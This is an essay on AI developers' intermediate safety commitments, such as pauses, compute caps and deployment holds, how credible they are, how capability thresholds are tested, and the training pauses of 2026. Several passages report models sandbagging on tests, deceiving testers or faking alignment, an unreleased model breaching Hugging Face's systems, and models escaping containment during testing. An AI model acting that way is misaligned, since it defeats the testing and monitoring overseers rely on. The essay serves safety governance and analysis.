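# Commitments an AI developer can make between full speed and stopping

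## The kinds of commitment and what makes one credible

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build them, and each new model is both a product and a tool for building the next one. A developer worried about where this leads has options between full speed and stopping. It can promise to pause if a model proves dangerous, to use less computing power than it could, to wait before using a new model in research, or to keep a finished model from the public. Promises like these, which limit the development or release of AI without ending either, are *intermediate commitments*.

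Developers usually gather their commitments in a *safety framework*, a published policy that sets out which abilities would worry the company and what it would do about them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and most such measures remain voluntary. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, or "pacing". He used the word to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In late November he disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

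### From training run to public release

A frontier model goes through several stages, and most commitments restrain only one or two of them.

In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, code and images and adjusts it until it predicts the next piece well, which can take months on many thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning is part of *post-training*, which means everything after pre-training. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, so a commitment that covers only pre-training misses a growing share of the progress.

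Then the developer tests what the model can do and how it behaves. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Each of those two levels is a *capability threshold*, a defined degree of dangerous ability that triggers stated duties. Testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

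A developer's own staff and systems can use a model before any customer sees it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define this *internal deployment* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and argue that the most advanced systems will always exist inside the developer first. Much of this internal use is AI research. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe developers increasingly using highly capable models to automate that research, with little outside oversight. Some internal checks exist, such as the review before internal deployment included in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

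Release also has stages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model under two names. Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone, while Mythos is open only to organisations that apply and pass a check. One model can be in limited access and general release at the same time, so a developer that makes a promise about "release" has to specify which it means.

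The stages overlap in other ways too. The outside evaluator METR (2026) dated its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. Anthropic's engineers were already using the model to help with large software migrations during prerelease testing.

| Kind of commitment | What the developer promises | Stage it restrains |
|---|---|---|
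| Conditional pause | To stop a named activity if a stated condition holds, until another stated condition holds | Most often pre-training and reinforcement learning |
| Compute cap | To stay under a limit on computing operations or hardware | Pre-training, reinforcement learning, sometimes research |
| Capability cap | To build nothing that scores above a set level on tests | Pre-training and reinforcement learning, with testing as the gauge |
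| Waiting period | To leave a fixed delay between finishing a model and using it to improve later models | Internal deployment |
| Deployment hold | To keep a finished model from outside users until a condition holds | Limited access and general release |
| Staged release | To admit wider groups one after another, with a check before each step | The passage from limited access to general release |

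A developer can fully comply with a deployment hold and still use the held model to design its successor. A delayed launch should therefore offer little reassurance to someone whose main fear is AI that speeds up AI research. Any commitment in the table can also be *reciprocal*, meaning it binds the developer only if others accept the same limit.

### The five parts of a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out the usual form of these promises in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until they are ready. His main example is a model that can talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer without adequate safeguards should not deploy such a model, or even store it, because anyone who steals the model's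 weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can undo its training to refuse.

The bare if-then formula leaves open who decides that X has happened, and how the developer may alter the text afterwards. A complete commitment has five parts: the trigger, the act promised, the condition for resuming, the judge, and the rule for changing the wording. Here is an invented promise that has all five:

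> If novices using one of our models complete more than 40% of the Institute's laboratory exercise, which uses a harmless stand-in for a pathogen, we will stop training that model and any successor within 48 hours. We will resume when the Institute repeats the exercise with our safeguards switched on and finds a rate below 10%. Only the Institute runs the exercise, and it publishes each result within a week. We may change this text after twelve months' public notice, but never during a pause.

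Anyone could tell from the published results whether the pause should be on, and would have a year's warning of any retreat from the promise. The promise still has faults. A model at 39% is hardly safer than one at 41%. The exercise covers only one danger, so a model that could break into a power grid would pass. And if the company funds the Institute, the Institute's independence is open to doubt.

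In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The trigger here is a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe. The sentence does not specify how many of them would have to change their minds, or how sure they would have to be. The act is to "stop", which might cover training, research, sales or all three, and there is no condition for resuming. Because the commitment appears in an essay rather than a policy, there is also no procedure for changing it. Anthropic judges whether the trigger has been met, and its leaders have the most to lose by giving up the belief. An outsider could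 never distinguish a company that still holds the belief from one that has lost it and carried on.

A trigger that depends on a belief has an advantage, since a belief can respond to a danger that nobody thought to write a test for. It would also be unfair to judge Amodei's sentence as a policy, because it was an aside explaining why he carries on. Elsewhere in the essay he describes voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, but the sentence itself should not count as a safeguard.

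One of those steps is much more exact. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The trigger, the act and the end date are all clear, though Anthropic decides which models count and can drop the rule because it adopted it "as an experiment". A precise promise can still restrain very little, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this one and attacks the 14 days as absurdly short.

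### Why restraint is hard to believe

A promise to hold back requires no sacrifice until it applies, which is when the developer has the most reason to break it. A pause triggered by dangerous capabilities, for example, takes effect just when the company has built its most capable system so far, which is probably also its most valuable.

A little arithmetic makes the problem plain. Let *G* be what the developer gains by breaking its word at that moment, *C* what it loses if outsiders find out, and *p* the probability that they do. A developer that cares only for its own interest keeps the promise when

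*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a selfish developer would gain $10 billion in sales and lead time by ignoring a pause it had promised, and exposure would cost it $15 billion. If the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected loss is $7.5 billion, so the developer breaks its promise. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is $12 billion, so it keeps the promise. Real companies employ people with consciences, and some would keep a promise at a loss. But outsiders cannot observe a conscience, so they have to ask whether a developer without one would keep the promise.

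*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade rival states that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is a harder version of the problem. It defines a *credible* commitment as one that the other side believes its maker will keep, and identifies two obstacles that also apply to companies.

Their "power shift" problem is that a penalty has to deter an actor who will be much stronger by the time it falls due. Sums that look huge today may look trivial to an organisation that powerful AI has made rich. In the inequality, *G* grows while *C* stays the same or shrinks. Their "type shift" problem is that intentions may change. A leader who made a commitment sincerely may be replaced within months, and those who stay may come to want different things, particularly once great power is within reach.

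### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how to make such a promise believable. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from the paradox that a bargainer can gain power over the other side by giving up some of his own freedom to choose. Schelling imagines a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and will hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He no longer has to bluff, because he has changed his own incentives and can show the seller the bet.

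Schelling also saw that the device fails if the seller pays the third party to release the man from the bet. The commitment is therefore stronger when the third party is harder to reach. The rule for changing the text matters for the same reason. A company that can rewrite its own safety framework at a board meeting can, in effect, release itself from its commitment.

The house buyer binds himself to win a better price. An AI developer's position is closer to Schelling's discussion of promises, which people need wherever an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat. He points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A firm benefits from this right because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it if they had no recourse when it failed to perform. Likewise, a developer that leaves no one able to hold it to its word cannot make a promise that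 others can rely on.

His advice on wording, most of which he gave for threats, also applies well here. He recommends tying a commitment to overt acts rather than intentions, and leaving as little discretion as possible, because everyone involved may prefer to ignore the commitment when the time comes to act on it. Loopholes weaken a commitment as soon as the other side notices them. If nobody can observe what matters, he suggests using something observable in its place, as an employer pays a salesman on his sales because it cannot measure his effort. A compute cap does the same, since an inspector can count chips far more easily than measure danger. Amodei's parenthesis goes against nearly all of this advice.

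Schelling adds that reputation can serve as the stake, but only if the audience knows both what the promise was and what happened.

Schelling also recommends dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, both will be tempted to cheat. If they instead take turns giving small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. By the same reasoning, the best defence of a 14-day waiting period is that a company earns some trust for a larger promise by publicly keeping a small one. The analogy is loose, because each person in Schelling's example gives only while the other does, whereas Anthropic adopted its 14-day period alone.

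### Four ways to pay for credibility

Scholars of international relations call an action a *costly signal* if its cost to the sender makes it credible. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI and described four kinds of costly signal. They differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

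With *tied hands*, the sender suffers a loss only if it later breaks its word. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. A company that makes this commitment and then skips a test loses standing with customers, staff and regulators.

The sender bears *sunk costs* at once, whatever it does afterwards, as when a developer builds large facilities for testing models. It bears *installment costs* in the future, again whatever it does. CSET's examples of installment costs include continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the chips in data centres. CSET also puts Anthropic's early caution with Claude in this category. Anthropic held the model back until another firm had released a similarly capable product, and could not recover what it lost by waiting.

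The sender pays *reducible costs* up front but can earn some of the money back through its later behavior. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow. Patell and Guest discuss a more direct form, an escrow, in which the sender hands over assets and recovers them only by keeping its word. An AI company could place a billion dollars with a trustee and get a tenth of it back each year that an auditor confirmed its compliance.

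These four are not equally useful for proving restraint. Patell and Guest give little weight to sunk and installment costs, because a bad actor will pay them too. A testing centre costs the same whether a company means to obey the results or ignore them, and a company that means to ignore them may have more to gain from looking trustworthy. The same doubt applies to sacrifices already made. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not. Even a spotless record would be evidence only of the company's character so far, and would not reduce the next temptation.

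The case against sunk costs is weaker for companies than for states. Patell and Guest consider a country so dominant that nobody could punish it afterwards. A company answers to courts and customers, and its best researchers can quit. Tied hands, which they judge too weak to restrain a dominant state, may therefore restrain a company reasonably well as long as someone monitors it. An escrow puts money at stake and does not depend on public anger, but the deposit would have to be very large, and there is little precedent for it.

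Patell and Guest also consider removing the forbidden option altogether, which they call a *foreclosure guarantee*. In Schelling's example, two countries agree not to use an island for war and make sure of it by ruining the island. For AI, this might mean hardware that cannot run certain systems, which Patell and Guest expect could still take several years to develop.

### Three tests

Three questions follow from the inequality, and they apply to every kind of commitment.

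*Can outsiders see whether the developer kept it?* This is *p*, and it depends heavily on the stage. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use has no such visible sign. This makes a waiting period much harder to check than a deployment hold. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with almost the same access as an employee.

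*Does the developer lose something by breaking the commitment?* This loss, *C*, may be damage to its reputation, a forfeited deposit or a legal penalty. It has to be large enough to still matter to a company that has grown much richer since it made the promise.

*Does it survive a rival moving ahead?* Developers are in a race, and *G* jumps when a competitor takes the lead. Some promises contain an *escape clause*, wording that lets the developer drop or loosen them in that case. Others survive because they require so little. Amodei would like the law to impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, but the period Anthropic has adopted on its own is 14 days. The shorter wait is more likely to survive a rival's advance because it delays the developer less.

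## Pauses tied to a capability threshold

Most safety frameworks contain some version of Karnofsky's if-then promise to stop if a dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards do. Karnofsky argues in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little while models are harmless. People who expect the danger soon will expect the promise to bring real safeguards soon, while those who expect the danger much later, or never, will expect the promise to require little beyond testing. A later pause also gives safety researchers more capable models to study than an immediate stop would. The promise is difficult to carry out because the developer has to measure an ability that nobody can safely try out.

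### Karnofsky's worked case

Few people know how to make chemical or biological weapons, and very few of them would want to. A model that could coach any determined novice, as in Karnofsky's example, would greatly increase the number of people able to make such weapons.

The commitment begins with a description of the dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the tripwire ability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. He does not specify how much damage counts as a catastrophe, but as a reference point he cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost $13.8 trillion in output.

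The safeguards have to protect against both misuse by users and theft of the model's weights. The developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may keep the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Karnofsky suggests testing the protection against users with a red team, a group that attacks the system and approves the safeguards only if its attacks fail. For theft, he points to guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on the security needed against different kinds of attacker.

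The ban on even storing a model without these safeguards also limits training. Finishing a training run leaves the model's weights on the developer's disks, so a developer without adequate security would break its promise by completing a dangerous model. It would have to stop before then to comply, and Karnofsky accepts that the commitment probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

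Karnofsky was less explicit about whether a developer must still delay if its rivals continue. His wording is "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter thought it would be odd to read those words as containing an unstated exception for when rivals are racing, although Karnofsky also suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for that situation.

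### Testing for the ability

To settle the matter, testers would recruit people who fit Karnofsky's description, give the model to half of them and only textbooks and search engines to the rest, tell everyone to make and release the weapon, and count the successes. Nobody can run this experiment, so testers use substitutes.

In the closest substitute, participants attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but these trials are slow and expensive. Another substitute replaces the AI with a human expert, who plays the part of a future model and advises novices over a chat program while a control group works without an adviser. The transcripts show where novices get stuck and how an expert helps them. Testers can turn those moments into quick questions for a model, such as working out from a photograph what has gone wrong. The cheapest tests just ask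 the model questions about chemistry and biology, and Karnofsky found in 2024 that most testing was of this kind.

Answering quiz questions is much easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that does badly on a quiz therefore very probably lacks the ability that would trigger a pause, but a model that does well may or may not have it. Once models do well on the cheap tests, the developer has to pay for the expensive ones or rely on judgement.

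A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. They may retrain the model to stop refusing, improve the prompts, or give the model tools and more computing time. Seven of the twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include a commitment to do this. OpenAI, for example, commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

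Tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Scores can also be too high when a model has memorised similar tasks from the web, so test designers try to keep their questions and answers offline.

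Because the tests are this rough, a careful developer acts before the model reaches the threshold, leaving what Karnofsky calls a buffer. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert requires Google to examine the model more closely, but does not by itself stop anything. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may move the alert threshold.

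### How quickly a margin runs out

The width of a safe margin depends on how fast models improve between tests. One measure of this is *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a year of progress with a threefold rise in computing power and a threefold rise in efficiency, which multiply to a ninefold rise in effective compute. At double that pace, two years' growth would fit into one, for an 81-fold rise (9 × 9).

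Suppose a developer finds that a model is a factor of six in effective compute below a threshold, the buffer in Anthropic's first policy, and tests again after six months. At the ordinary pace, effective compute triples in that time, so the model is still a factor of two below the threshold at the second test. At double the pace, effective compute grows ninefold, and the model crosses the threshold after about five months, a month before the second test can detect it.

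Testing every three months would catch the faster model with a factor of two still in hand. The developer would then have less than two months to finish its safeguards or stop training. So the margin has to cover the time needed to build safeguards as well as the interval between tests. If effective compute grows by a factor *r* each year, the tests are *t* years apart and the safeguards take *s* years to prepare, the margin *m* is wide enough when

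*r*^(*t* + *s*) < *m*.

With six months between tests and six months of preparation, even ordinary ninefold growth is too much for a sixfold margin.

AI progress is also uneven. A better prompting method or a new tool can suddenly raise what an existing model can do, without further training. And if AI speeds up AI research, developers will cross the same capability margin in less time with each generation of models. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal set their margin in time, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. An AI developer could also set its margin in time, and widen the capability gap whenever research accelerates.

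Anthropic has moved away from fixed numbers. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. It also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and it dropped the figure because it could not predict such a margin with confidence using its methods. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Dropping the sixfold figure was reasonable, since a margin that nobody can measure offers false comfort, but without a number outsiders cannot work out how much room is left before the threshold.

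### What developers promise to halt

In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere covered neither. METR counted generously, including NVIDIA for a phrase about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which specifies no trigger.

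G42's clause has the clearest logic. Under it, the company restricts deployment if its protection against misuse is inadequate, and pauses further work on the model's capabilities if its protection against theft is inadequate. Misuse usually requires access to the finished product, whereas a thief needs only the weights and can take them as soon as training produces them.

Several of the largest developers have since changed their policies. The table compares the wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and the current Google and Anthropic policies with xAI's 2025 deployment criteria.

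| Developer | When it must hold back release | When it must hold back further development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At "High" capability, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | At "Critical" capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | At a critical capability level, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable | At a critical capability level, until it judges the security of the weights adequate |
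| Anthropic | When a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic either has a clear lead or faces only rivals with strong safety measures | Same conditions as for release |
| Meta | When a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, until it has validated safeguards | Same conditions as for release |
| xAI (2025) | When a model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, or is dishonest at least half the time on a test called MASK | No clause |

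At OpenAI's High level, a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while at its Critical level, a model could open an unprecedented route. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting these rules in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

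Google mainly promises to hold back deployment. For the misuse thresholds, it requires measures such as monitoring and safety training only before external release, and explicitly exempts internal deployment and further development. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, it extends the requirement to "high-risk internal deployment". Further development does require adequate security for the model's weights, but Google can judge that security adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models. A low standard across the industry could therefore meet this condition.

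Anthropic's duty to delay is the narrowest. It applies only once AI can replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is in the lead, the duty lapses when it no longer believes the lead is significant. For weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain specified protections but has no matching duty to delay. Its first policy plainly committed it to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the newer text has no gate before deployment: "You can just release things." That is slightly too harsh, because Anthropic must explain publicly why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and another senior officer must also approve each risk report, though no test result obliges them to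 refuse.

Meta's wording is the broadest. Meta undertakes to "deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", and it has lowered the threshold at which this commitment applies. Its earlier framework applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a developer could avoid that condition by pointing to a similar model elsewhere. Meta's own executives assign the risk level.

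xAI's numbers were the easiest to check, and they illustrate how little precision can be worth. MASK measures whether a model is honest, and a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the test has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. In June 2026 the company published a newer document, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in which it undertakes to keep evaluating whether emerging risks meet its thresholds of significance and severity.

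### When the tests cannot settle the question

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this on internal tests and expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. A promise that begins "if a model has capability X" doesn't specify what to do when a model might have it, so the outcome depends on whether the developer must show that the capability is present or that it is absent.

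Suppose a delay costs a developer $2 billion, and a catastrophe would cost as much as the Covid-19 estimate, $13.8 trillion. The delay is then worth it to the world if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 6,900. By that standard, "cannot rule out" is ample reason to stop. But Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a tripwire ability, so a developer that always stopped on suspicion might never start again. The developer also pays the $2 billion itself, while other people would suffer most of the harm, so it has a reason to demand more proof than the public would want.

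A sensible compromise attaches lighter duties to suspicion that a model has crossed the threshold and heavier ones to stronger evidence. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis it would have owed if the model had crossed the threshold. Publishing a report is much less demanding than halting a training run, so this is only weak evidence of what a developer would do when the duty is to pause. OpenAI's temporary pause in frontier training in 2026 is a better test.

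### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested could do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The cheap quizzes are the most vulnerable because their value lies in inferring from a low score that a model is safe, and a sandbagging model would also score low. High scores are harder to fake because, unless it has memorised the answers, a model cannot succeed at a task beyond its ability.

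Testers can train the model further on the task, which may bring out an ability it was hiding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to minimise the risk of deception during tests, and the methods it lists, as quoted by METR, include fine-tuning. A developer can also look at evidence other than test scores. Google may use records of how much its own research has sped up to judge whether a model has reached the company's thresholds for AI research. These records are harder for a model to distort than test results, though a model that capable may still be able to distort them. Anthropic warns that AI systems at that level might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so the company would have to treat its own evidence as suspect.

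### Danger before release, and discovery after it

In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A promise about release would not have applied, because OpenAI had not released the model. A capability test at the end of training can also come too late, and the test itself may be dangerous. Axios reported that models from OpenAI and other laboratories had escaped their safeguards and isolated environments during testing. OpenAI responded by working on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

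OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and a model well below that level can do real damage. A trigger suited to this danger would be based on tests of saved copies of the model, run in a secure environment at intervals during training. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a clause of this type. If a model in pre-training matched the capabilities of one that already needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

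The opposite problem is that a developer may discover too late that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a company releases a model in March, and in June a researcher finds a prompt that makes it give competent advice on weapons. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would first try quick fixes such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, and if the problem was security it would delete the weights.

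These remedies work only while the developer controls every copy of the model. Once it has published the weights, it cannot recall them, so Karnofsky considers a separate commitment never to openly release a model with the tripwire ability. Late discovery is also hard to repair when the dangerous ability is AI research, because the model may already have helped design its successor, and deleting the model would not undo that work.

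### The retroactive objection

Critics of if-then commitments sometimes argue that developers writing them in 2020 would probably have agreed to stop if a model deceived its makers, or pretended to share their goals while under observation. Models have since done these things in experiments, or come close enough that people dispute whether they did, and development has continued. These critics conclude that developers should act as though they had made that commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. On this view, a model falling just short of the threshold is no reason to continue, because a tripwire is meant to stop any system that looks potentially dangerous.

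A change Anthropic made to one of its own thresholds supports the objection. Under its first policy, from 2023, a certain level of autonomous replication would trigger stronger safeguards. METR describes autonomous replication as a model's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own operation and earn the money to continue. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts further tests and faster preparation but no longer triggers the safeguards automatically.

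Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought that level of the ability required the stronger safeguards. This is the best general reply to the objection, because a threshold is a guess about which abilities lead to harm. If later evidence shows the guess was wrong, a developer that sticks to it gives up useful work and gains no safety. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests then in use might look ill-conceived within a year or two.

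The reply succeeds only where the developer can explain why the ability turned out to be less dangerous than it seemed, and the absence of a disaster so far doesn't explain that. People worried about deceptive models mainly because of what stronger ones might do, so the worry isn't disproved by weak models that deceived their testers without causing serious harm. On the other hand, the pause proposed in the objection would end only when safety researchers agreed, and they disagree about so much that it could last indefinitely.

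The timing of a revision also matters, because a developer has the strongest motive to revise a threshold when its models are getting close to it. Anthropic changed the definition of its AI research threshold in July 2026, five months after calling that threshold hard to rule out. Under the new definition, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. The change is reasonable, since the company wants to detect runaway acceleration and a steady pace is not that. But someone writing in 2020 might well have called such heavy dependence on AI to do research a reason to stop.

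A developer could answer much of the objection by publishing, next to each threshold, the evidence that would justify removing it, and by letting an outside body decide whether that evidence exists. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. This checks the executives who propose the changes, but the company that the threshold is supposed to restrain still makes the decision.

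## Training pauses companies have carried out

A promise to pause requires little of a company until something triggers it, so companies' actions once they had a reason to stop are better evidence than anything they wrote beforehand. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI halted parts of its frontier training twice, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
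|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level | A research model gained limited internet access | No incident, according to the company |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluations and tool use by the most capable models | The start of pre-training for the next model |
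| What continued | Smaller runs under stricter controls | ChatGPT and the public programming interface | Work outside pre-training |
| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run, which restarted on 28 August | Between 6 and 11 days | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Condition for resuming | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
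| Judge | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Cost | Delayed research, and monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing it covers | Several days of training, and the whole of the affected run | At least six weeks, and staff moved to security |

### OpenAI's August halt

According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the July break-in at Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released. Astra was not involved, so the announcement on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities was a separate reason to slow down.

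OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could restart. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run. Smaller runs continued, partly so that researchers could study how the models behaved before starting the largest one. When OpenAI described these measures on 18 August, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research.

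The dates of the two-week halt are unclear. OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense and later said it came after the Hugging Face incident, but did not say when it began or ended. ABC News reported that the company "would pause" some training, while Deutscher (2026), covering the same announcement in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, wrote that it had recently done so. The public probably learned of the halt only when it was over.

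OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding with the largest run. It did not say how much evidence would be enough.

The most lasting change was to monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and refer anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, which is a sensible default.

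Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the jobs it considered most dangerous. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this monitoring did not cover the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

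OpenAI says monitoring takes extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing (running a model rather than updating it) that it monitors. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because OpenAI also has computing that it does not monitor. If monitored jobs used 30% of a developer's chips, monitoring them would take the equivalent of another 6% of its chips.

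Monitoring may eventually delay OpenAI's research more than the August halt did. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, a ten-week run made up entirely of monitored inference would take twelve weeks, so OpenAI could lose as much time on each such run as it did in the halt. OpenAI has not published a dollar figure, but it wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

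### What changed before Astra's release

By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the suspicion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI went ahead with the release because its framework allows it to release a Critical model once the safeguards are good enough.

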